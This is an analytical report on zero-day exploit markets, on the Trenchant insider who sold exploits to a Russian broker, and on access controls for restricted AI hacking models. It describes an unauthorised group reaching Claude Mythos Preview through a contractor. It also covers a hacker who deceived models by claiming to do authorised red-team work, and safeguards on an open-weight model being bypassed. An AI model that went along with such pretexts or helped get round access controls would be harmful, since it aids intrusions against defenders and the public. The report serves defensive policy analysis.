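Every figure in the table is a maximum. Crowdfense offers between $10,000 and $9 million for full chains or "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", according to terms quoted by Security Affairs. The top figure is for a zero-click chain delivered by text message. Crowdfense pays proportionally less for part of a chain, and a researcher's unreleased finding is usually a single flaw, often without an exploit.

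The seller also has to wait for the money. Maor Shwartz, who founded a brokerage called Q-recon, described his terms at a conference in 2019, and Ellis repeats them. The buyer paid nothing in advance, had about two weeks to test the exploit, paid a share if it worked, and paid the rest over three to six months. For deals under $100,000, the seller got the money only after the tests. Payment in instalments shifts much of the risk of an early patch to the seller, because the buyer can stop paying if the vendor fixes the flaw.

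Brokers also take a commission. Shwartz charged companies 17% and governments 15%, and another well-known broker, who calls himself "the grugq", reported charging about the same.

Exploits also need maintenance. Any phone update can break an exploit chain, even when the vendor has not noticed the flaw, because the exploit may depend on exact memory locations. Ellis gives the illustrative example of a $7 million chain that costs $200,000 a month to keep working, which would add $2.4 million in the first year. A buyer may therefore care as much about the seller's continued help as about the code.

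Finally, a high offer is good publicity. Operation Zero was little known before it offered $20 million, and the announcement brought it free coverage in the technology press around the world. The offer may have been serious, but no public record shows anyone collecting that sum.

### A worked example

Crowdfense lists a working exploit chain for desktop Chrome at $1.5 million. If a state's hackers spent months posing as researchers, as the North Koreans did, and stole such a chain, their copy would be worth less than that.

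1. **Exclusivity.** A broker pays for something that only the buyer will have. The thief's victim still has the original and may sell it or show it to others. *Assumption: this halves the value,* to $750,000.
2. **Reliability.** A researcher's chain may work on one test computer and crash on others. *Assumption: the thief has an even chance of turning it into a dependable tool.* That leaves $375,000.
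3. **Expected life.** The victim may report the flaws to Google. *Assumption: the posted price presumes a year of use, and the fix reaches most users after three months.* A quarter of $375,000 is about $94,000.

Only the last step can be tested against data. Ellis cites a 2017 study by the think tank RAND, which found that a zero-day typically survived for 6.9 years and that somebody else had a 5.7% chance each year of discovering the same flaw. Ellis thinks the survival figure is much too high for 2026. The figure also describes flaws that their owners kept secret. If the victim was a researcher who never reported anything, the third discount would mostly disappear and the chain would still be worth about $375,000 to the thief.

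The campaign also costs $80,000, *assuming that three people work on it full time for six months, at $4,000 a month each including overheads, and spend another $8,000 on servers, domains and accounts*. Leaked documents and court documents about i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest that this scale is reasonable. I-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into, and about $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry.

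On these numbers, a campaign that stole one exploit chain from a researcher who reports flaws would make a small profit. Campaigns against researchers who keep their exploits secret would be profitable even if only about one in four succeeded. Stealing exploits for single flaws looks much less profitable. Crowdfense lists an exploit for gaining higher privileges on Windows at $100,000, and the same three discounts reduce that to about $6,000, so the hackers would need thirteen such exploits to cover their costs.

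The result depends on what the hackers use as bait. The North Koreans lost an Internet Explorer zero-day when they sent it to ENKI. If we assume that exploit would have sold for $100,000, the cost of the campaign rises to $180,000, and one exploit chain from a researcher who reports flaws no longer covers it.

A state may still think the campaign worthwhile, because market prices don't reflect everything it gains. North Korea cannot easily buy from brokers that serve Western governments, whatever it is willing to pay. The same campaign can also yield passwords, other people's research and access to an employer's network. But the example does make it unlikely that a state would run a months-long campaign just to steal one ordinary flaw from someone who was about to report it.

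### How Williams took the exploits

Trenchant sells its exploits only to the American government and close allies. Its parent company, L3Harris, created it in 2018 by merging Azimuth with a second Australian firm, Linchpin Labs. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining one of Trenchant's predecessors by 2016.

Trenchant kept its most sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no internet connection, so outsiders could not reach it online. Williams, however, had permission to use the network. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) describes how he took the code, based on the court record. He copied it onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney and moved it to a personal computer. There he removed anything that pointed to himself or to Trenchant, then sent the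 code to the broker in encrypted form.

He also had "super user" access, which let him see all activity, logs and data on the network, according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. A colleague checking those logs might have noticed him copying products he had no reason to copy, but as a senior manager he would have had an easy explanation.

The charging document, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists seven trade secrets stolen between April 2022 and June 2025, and an eighth that Williams passed on between June and August 2025. The public record does not show which products they targeted. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* calls them "cyber-exploit components", so some may have been parts of exploit chains.

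In October 2024, Trenchant learned, apparently from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the employee who ran the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no break-in and established only that a former employee had once connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

The FBI was also investigating, and on 2 July 2025 its agents asked Williams how somebody could steal code from the secure network without setting off an alarm. He suggested that a person with access could copy it to a phone or an external drive, which was what he had done. He had sent the eighth item to the Russians days before. On 6 August the agents interviewed him again. After about an hour they confronted him with his contracts and the records of his cryptocurrency payments, and he confessed.

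### The payments

Williams first wrote to the broker in April 2022 as "John Taylor", and it is not clear whether the broker ever learned who he was. Prosecutors thought he chose a Russian buyer simply because it paid the highest public rates. They did not name the broker in court, but the Treasury later confirmed that it was Operation Zero.

He signed a separate contract for each item, and Zetter gives the price of three.

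- The first item, in April 2022, was worth about $240,000, with more to come once the broker had confirmed that it worked and if Williams supplied updates.
- The second, in December 2023, was worth $2 million.
- The eighth, in June 2025, was worth $500,000, as $300,000 at once and two later payments of $100,000.

In one case the manager, who worked for an American contractor, also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month to help keep the stolen exploits working for a Russian company. The terms were much like those Shwartz had described.

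Williams was to receive about $4 million under the eight contracts, which leaves an average of roughly $250,000 for each of the five items whose prices are unknown. He actually received about $1.3 million, an average of about $162,000 per item.

Ellis compares this average with the $20 million that Operation Zero advertised and concludes that a broker's price list shows only the upper limit of the market. The conclusion is right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The $20 million was for a complete phone exploit chain, and Williams may have sold components, or exploits for something other than phones. He also sold his first item more than a year before the offer. The $2 million contract is a fairer comparison because he signed it less than three months after Operation Zero advertised between $200,000 and $20 million for mobile exploits. According to the court record, the contract price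 was consistent with that offer. It was a tenth of the advertised maximum and, like that maximum, was an amount promised, not necessarily paid.

Trenchant paid Williams more than $2.25 million over the same three years, much more than the Russians paid him. He told the court he had been suffering from depression, burnout and financial difficulties. Prosecutors said he had a taste for luxury, and pointed to more than $718,000 spent on holidays and a $300,000 down payment on a house. The property the government wanted him to forfeit includes 22 watches, several of them fake Rolexes.

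This was a very cheap way for a state to get exploits. Operation Zero paid about $1.3 million for eight items that professionals had written for government customers, and the supplier offered to maintain them. Operation Zero did not have to invent a persona or use up one of its own exploits as bait.

### What Trenchant lost

The American government put Trenchant's loss at $35 million. The figure comes from Williams, who told the FBI that the first and third of the eight items were worth about that much. He had sold the first for $240,000. He may have exaggerated, but a large difference between the exploits' value to Trenchant and the price he got is plausible. Trenchant could sell the same exploit to several allied governments and charge them for years of support, while an anonymous seller of stolen exploits had to take what one broker offered.

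Williams's lawyer complained that the defence received only a summary of the company's losses, the day before sentencing. The court has kept the details sealed. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that in May 2026 the judge ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of an earlier $1.3 million. That is less than a third of what prosecutors asked for. The judgment replaced a hearing at which the two sides would have argued over the amount, so it does not establish what the exploits were worth.

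Little is known outside the sealed proceedings about the harm to other people either. The chief prosecutor in Washington said the tools "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", but the government has not publicly identified any. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he later sold at least one more item. The iPhone exploit kit Coruna may contain some of Trenchant's work, but no public court document connects it with Williams's sales.

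### The sentence and the sanctions

Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had wanted nine years.

Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products rather than classified government tools, that Operation Zero also had private customers, and that prosecutors had no proof Williams knew or intended that a foreign government would get them. Williams also said he had picked the products least likely to do harm. The lawyer's argument about proof may explain why prosecutors charged him with theft of trade secrets and nothing more serious. It is a weak defence of his conduct, because Operation Zero openly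 advertises that it sells to the Russian government, and Williams had spent his career in this business and would have understood that the Russian government could end up with the exploits.

On the day the Trenchant executive was sentenced, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, whose legal name is Matrix LLC, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that the Treasury said the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom the Treasury did not name. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* lists the others the Treasury sanctioned.

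- Special Technology Services, a company in the Emirates that Zelenyuk controls, according to the Treasury.
- Marina Vasanovich, Zelenyuk's assistant.
- Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot criminal gang.
- Azizjon Mamashoyev and his brokerage, which the Treasury calls Advance Security Solutions and which operates in the Emirates and Uzbekistan. This is apparently the newcomer that had offered $20 million the summer before.

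If the Treasury is right about these links, the two highest public offers came from connected businesses, and the second is weak evidence of what independent buyers would pay. Kucherov's presence on the list also suggests that an exploit sold to a broker that supplies governments may end up with criminals, although the Treasury did not say that he had received any of Trenchant's exploits.

Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that the sanctions were the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, an American law against stealing trade secrets. The sanctions make it illegal for Americans to deal with the broker and harder for it to use banks. They will do little to stop the Russian broker from paying an anonymous seller in cryptocurrency, which is how it paid Williams.

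### The exploit developer whom Apple warned

Trenchant's internal inquiry also harmed one of its developers. In February 2025 the company called him to its London office for what he thought was a team-building day. Instead, Williams told him by video that the company suspected him of working for someone else and was suspending him. Trenchant took his devices and later fired him. Former colleagues told him that the company suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits.

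TechCrunch told his story in October 2025 under the pseudonym Jay Gibson, two days before the charges against Williams became public. On 5 March 2025, about a month after his suspension, Apple had warned him that somebody had targeted his personal iPhone with mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments. He turned the phone off and bought a new one. TechCrunch thought he might be the first publicly documented case of someone who builds such tools being targeted with them.

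An expert who examined the phone found no sign of infection at first and wanted to look further, but that required a full copy of its contents, which Gibson did not want to hand over. It is therefore unknown whether the attack succeeded. No one has publicly identified the attacker, and Apple does not name attackers in its warnings.

Gibson suspected that the spyware attack was connected to his dismissal. The timing gives this some support, since the company and the FBI were both looking for a leak, and a government that had bought Trenchant's exploits would have wanted to know who was selling them. But Apple can take a while to detect an attack, so this one may have come before his suspension. TechCrunch's sources also said that Apple had recently warned other spyware and exploit developers, which fits a wider effort against such developers at least as well as an investigation of Gibson alone.

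A foreign intelligence service would have had a simpler motive for targeting Gibson, because he knew how to break into iPhones. His phone should not have held any of Trenchant's exploits, which the company kept on its air-gapped network. But an attacker could still have learned from the phone who else worked there, what they were discussing and which of them were unhappy.

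## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and how outsiders got in, 2026

Trenchant could keep its exploits on a network with no internet connection because few people needed to use them. AI companies whose models can find flaws and write exploits want defenders around the world to use those models, and these defenders connect over the internet. In 2026 the companies settled on restricted access. They withhold a model, or a less guarded version of one, from the public because of its hacking ability, but let chosen organisations or people use it.

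The model runs on servers belonging to its maker or a cloud company. Users with restricted access send it requests and receive answers, but they do not get a copy of the model. An outsider therefore needs a working login or an API key, which is a secret string that a program sends in place of a password.

### Project Glasswing

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release it generally. Instead, it set up a programme to give defenders access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: the large cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and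 Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, but Anthropic did not list them.

Partners could use the model through Anthropic's service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for this use. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent and $125 for every million they got back. Anthropic expected partners to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, and run penetration tests.

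Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, also describes tools that the company and its partners had built to help partners use the model. One maps a body of code, starts several copies of the model to scan different parts of it, sorts the results and writes reports. Another identifies the parts an attacker would most likely target. By then, the roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, faster than people could check and fix them.

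On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that many of them worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, though the announcement did not list them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

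OpenAI had started its own scheme two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented it on 5 February as a pilot for defenders, alongside basic safeguards for all users. Anthropic at first withheld a whole model, whereas OpenAI checked users' identities and then made its models refuse fewer of their requests. In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, the scheme still blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into systems without permission. From 1 June, users also needed a phishing-resistant login, such as a physical key that works only on the genuine website. Such a login should defeat fake login pages like those ShinyHunters used against ReliaQuest.

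### From a chat group to the model

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that outsiders were using Mythos Preview within hours of its announcement. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web) and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarise Bloomberg's account.

1. Hackers broke into Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models. The information they took, which later leaked, included some about Anthropic's past practices.
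2. A private group on Discord was collecting information about unreleased AI models. One of its members worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had access to a system there.
3. On 7 April the group guessed the web address of Mythos Preview. It knew the pattern of Anthropic's addresses for other models, partly from the Mercor leak.
4. With the guessed address and the contractor's access, the group got into the model that same day.
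5. The group used the model regularly for the next two weeks, then showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Guessing the web address should not have been enough to gain access. Web addresses are hard to keep secret, so a well-designed service also checks whether each account has permission. The contractor's access evidently satisfied whatever check there was. It is not publicly known whether that account had permission to use Mythos Preview or whether the system failed to check. The Next Web called the incident a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. That seems fair, though Anthropic had chosen the vendor and given it access.

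This was also the second lapse involving the model. Its existence first became public because somebody had left details of it in a public database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

### What Anthropic confirmed

In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected Anthropic's core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The statement did not mention Discord, Mercor, a guessed address or the date of entry.

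Those details come from Bloomberg, and at least some of them from one person. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* notes that Bloomberg interviewed someone who worked for the contractor. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in late April, but much weaker evidence of when its members first got in, and it can't show what they had used the model for. The group said it was only curious and had not attacked anybody, but nobody outside Anthropic could check this.

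A week later, on 28 April, the Californian government agency Cal-CSIC issued a bulletin about the incident. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) puts the number of people at three, citing public reporting, and adds that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other problems of this kind. The revocation shows that the access was real. The bulletin is otherwise not a strong source, since it relies on press reports and gets the launch date wrong by a week.

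Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller account since. It had some reason to play down the matter. At the time it was suing the Defense Department, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, and its case rested partly on the claim that it carefully controlled access to its best models.

### Whether a state could have done the same

Nobody has reported that a state was involved. David Lindner, security chief of the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". He gave no evidence for this. He reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. That is a decent argument, but only that a state could have got in.

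A state could certainly have used the same method, which needed leaked information from one supplier and a cooperative person at another. It could have recruited the contractor, tricked him or stolen his password. Williams had shown at Trenchant how much one person with legitimate access can take, and hundreds of North Koreans apply for jobs at security firms.

No reports describe a state gaining access, but this is weak reassurance because the Discord group became known by talking to a journalist, which a spy would not do. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked about it. If it had not, three hobbyists went undetected for two weeks, and a careful intruder might have lasted longer. The accounts describe the group only using the model, and none mentions it obtaining a copy of the model or any partner's unreleased findings.

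Later evidence is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Mythos or Fable, the guarded version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public in June. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another AI model on a better model's answers without permission. It may have had nothing to do with restricted access, since Fable was open to anyone. But the report is a selection of notable cases, and it can only include misuse that Anthropic detected.

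### Partners who wanted to stay unnamed

Under the original agreements, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners themselves had pushed for confidentiality because they did not want to expose sensitive findings and feared that publicity about their role could make them targets.

In May Anthropic loosened the rules to let partners say that they belonged to the programme and share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies, the public or the press. Partners still had to follow coordinated disclosure. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had argued in a letter to Anthropic that no contract should stop a company from warning others about an urgent danger. Anthropic had already begun telling partners about the new terms when he sent it.

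The account of the partners' fears comes from Anthropic, which was being criticized for its rules at the time and had an interest in saying that the secrecy was the partners' idea. In ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, a spokesperson said that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, only protections that partners "asked for at the outset". Neither article quotes a partner. The explanation is still easy to believe, because attackers had already targeted several of the named partners. During the SolarWinds campaign, Russia's SVR read Microsoft's source code and tried to read CrowdStrike's email.

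When the programme grew in June, Anthropic declined to name the new members, saying only that they included government organisations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. Most of the roughly 200 members were therefore not on any public list.

This silence gives modest protection. Outsiders can guess that a software maker has access to the model when it suddenly fixes several times as many flaws as usual, and Palo Alto Networks had released more than five times its normal number of patches. Staff may also mention the model on their professional profiles. Some members have decided that publicity is worth the risk. The defence contractor Booz Allen lets Anthropic advertise that a Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days.

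### From Glasswing to a verification programme

On 9 June Anthropic began offering two versions of its next model. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that pass some risky questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both. It partly relented before the end of the month, allowing more than 100 "trusted" American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received Mythos 5 for testing, as reported in The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

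A much larger program then replaced Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest level. All three levels now include Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest version, which came out in November. The conditions below come from *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's guide for applicants.

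| Level | Typical work | Who may apply | Most users allowed | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No set limit for organisations | Proof of identity; for organisations, two-factor login and API keys that last at most a week |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Also phishing-resistant login, background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of professional standing |
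| Specialized Access | Attacking power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers with their operators' permission | Organisations | 25 | Also single sign-on, malware protection and a review carried out with the American government |

Because the keys expire quickly, a thief can do less with a stolen one. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level will require a phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived keys. To look for misuse, Anthropic also keeps records of what most participants do with the models, and these could help it spot a stolen account.

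Anthropic largely takes an organisation's word on several of the other conditions. The organisation has to "attest" that it runs background checks and controls its devices. Anthropic's software enforces some rules. A team that exceeds its user limit loses access until it is back within the limit, and at the two higher levels administrators can add only people from the team named in the application. Firms that rely on outside testers must have the testers apply separately.

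These rules might have stopped a customer's contractor from letting friends in, but they would not necessarily have stopped the group that got in through a contractor working for Anthropic in April. The guide for applicants does not cover what Anthropic now requires of its own vendors.

In April, about 50 organisations held restricted access, many of them with large security departments. Under the new programme, a lone researcher can apply with a passport or driving licence, a description of the work and perhaps a live selfie, and can expect an answer in about two days. Many of the people North Korean hackers befriended in 2020 would probably qualify.

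On 30 November Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud built for sensitive government work. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), American citizens operate that part of the cloud.

### OpenAI, Google and the models nobody outside can use

OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as reviewing code and Daybreak Red for simulating attacks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Red customers on 5 November and said the rest would get it within weeks. Google has a similar scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on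 hacking.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts programs' requests only from networks that OpenAI has approved. This would make a stolen key much less useful, because a thief would first have to get inside the customer's network or send requests through a computer there.

Restricted models are no longer always much more capable than public ones. The security lab Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, though it did better on long tasks with many steps. TrustList's directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. In both cases, much of the benefit for approved users is that the restricted model refuses fewer requests.

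The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released at all, though some of these come out later. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra in August because safety tests had found critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then launched it in September. Until a model is released, mainly the company's staff have access to it, along with any contractors and testers it lets in.

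## What a state would gain by targeting holders of restricted AI access

A state that broke into an organisation with restricted AI access could use the organisation's account, and could copy the details of unpatched flaws the organisation had found with the model and the software and instructions it had written to get good results. The flaws are probably worth the most, because by the end of 2026 a capable state could get a similar model and tools without stealing them, but could not so easily get a long list of specific unpatched flaws.

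### Use of the model

A thief with a working login or API key can ask a restricted model to find flaws and write exploits. This would have been a real advantage in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave several of its models 18 recent Firefox security patches and had them attack the flaws the patches fixed. According to SecurityWeek, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 built two, and two other models built one each. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April had access for two weeks.

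But the AI company can close the account as soon as it notices the intruder. If Anthropic discovered the intrusion later, it could also check its records to see which programs the spies had been attacking and warn the makers. The state would then lose the zero-days it had just found.

The intruder's requests might not look suspicious. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing authorised red-team work, and in more than 1,000 sessions they flagged only ten violations. A spy using the account of a firm that really does such work would have even better cover. An unfamiliar network or a jump in the bill would be more likely to expose the spy than the requests themselves.

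The advantage also fades as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. By September it had published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which said that such models had arrived. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete exploits on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found the previous GLM version about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

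Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the test and the date. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and put the cyber gap at six to seven months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for two older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap in general ability seems to be smaller, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days in December.

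Stealing access to a restricted model would give a state a head start of roughly six months, and only if it got in soon after the model appeared. A state that instead runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no records with an American company.

### Tools and methods

A good model still needs software around it, often called a harness, to search a large program well. The scanning tool that Anthropic built with its Glasswing partners is one example. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's sudden success at finding flaws mainly to better models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering out bad results. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests of a model alone understate the danger, because attackers use it with a harness and other tools.

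A state that steals a harness can connect it to GLM-5.3 or its own model, and the victim cannot switch it off. The victim may not know about the theft, since copying a folder of code can look like ordinary work and none of the harness's later use passes through the victim's systems.

However, much of this material is available without a break-in. Anthropic gives its harness and reusable instructions to qualifying customers' security teams on request, and Cisco has published a specification for a system like the one it uses. Attackers have also built their own systems. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes two Chinese undergraduates who set up a lead copy of Claude to divide work among other copies. One of their workflows, which searched network device software, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

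If two students could do this, a state agency does not need to steal a bank's harness. General-purpose tools probably go out of date quickly, because each new model needs different tooling. Notes on a particular product would be more useful to a thief, such as the list of likely targets that Anthropic's tools produce for a partner's code. That list would stay useful until the vendor substantially rewrote the code.

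### Counting the unpatched flaws

Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The partners have not published full accounts of what they found and fixed, so the best public figures come from Anthropic's search of open-source software.

Anthropic's models first identify possible software flaws. Six outside security firms check some of these and write reports for the software's maintainers, while Anthropic sends others to the maintainers directly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the totals for reports and patches as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest totals.

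| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, reported flaws increased by about 3,500 and known patches by about 530. The maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

A spy would probably be most interested in confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those. The remaining 4,100 or so include duplicates and flaws that somebody else had already reported. The rest are flaws that the maintainers may not know about and so may not be fixing.

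### How many of the flaws a thief could use

The estimate below covers only the 5,087 reported flaws.

usable flaws = findings held × share that are real × share exploitable × share not yet patched on users' machines

The estimate assumes that 80% of the reported vulnerabilities are real, with a range from 50% to 94%. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the firms' figure also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the high rate. He cites the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, who received five findings and judged one to be a real vulnerability. Curl is one project, so its 20% rate is too low for the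 whole list.

The estimate assumes that 20% of the flaws are exploitable, with a range from 5% to 44%. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches (44%) and 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches (38%). Those rates are high for a mixed list of flaws, because vendors had already decided that these ones needed security patches. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as serious, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3% of the same set. Anthropic also reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited only two of several dozen Firefox flaws and could not escape the browser's sandbox.

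The estimate assumes that 90% of the reported flaws are not yet patched on users' machines, with a range from 70% to 95%. On 2 November, 88% had no known patch. The true share could be higher, because people take time to install updates, or lower, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings held | 5,087 | 5,087 | 5,087 |
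| Share that are real | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Share exploitable | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Share not yet patched | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| **Usable flaws** | **about 90** | **about 730** | **about 2,000** |

The result depends mainly on what share of the flaws a thief could exploit. Changing only that share moves the middle estimate to about 180 at 5% and about 1,600 at 44%. Faster patching would matter much less, at least within this range, since a thief would still have about 570 usable flaws if 70% were unpatched instead of 90%.

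The same calculation for 22 May, with 95% unpatched, gives about 240. The list of usable flaws therefore roughly tripled in five months, even though maintainers were fixing flaws throughout.

Even the low estimate equals the 90 zero-days that Google saw attackers exploit in all of 2025. The comparison overstates the list's value, because the flaws Google counted were good enough for real attacks, while many on Anthropic's list are in programs that few spies care about, and others would be only one link in an exploit chain. But a state with a particular target may need only one serious flaw, and the flaws Anthropic has already published include one that let an attacker take over a FreeBSD computer without logging in. Another, in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine.

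### How long stolen flaws last

By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. But a flaw can remain unpatched after it is published. By late August, more than 90 days had passed since Anthropic reported the 1,596 flaws in the May count. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those flaws, nearly 1,000 would still have been unpatched, apart from any that Anthropic later withdrew or whose patches it missed. A copy of the findings stolen in May could therefore have remained useful for more than five months.

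Companies usually fix flaws in their own products faster, because the people who find the flaws can also patch them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a public model. If the same middle estimates for the shares of real and exploitable flaws applied to Cloudflare's 2,000 findings, and a quarter were still unpatched when the thief arrived, the thief would get about 80 usable flaws. Most would work only against Cloudflare, and the thief would have to use them quickly.

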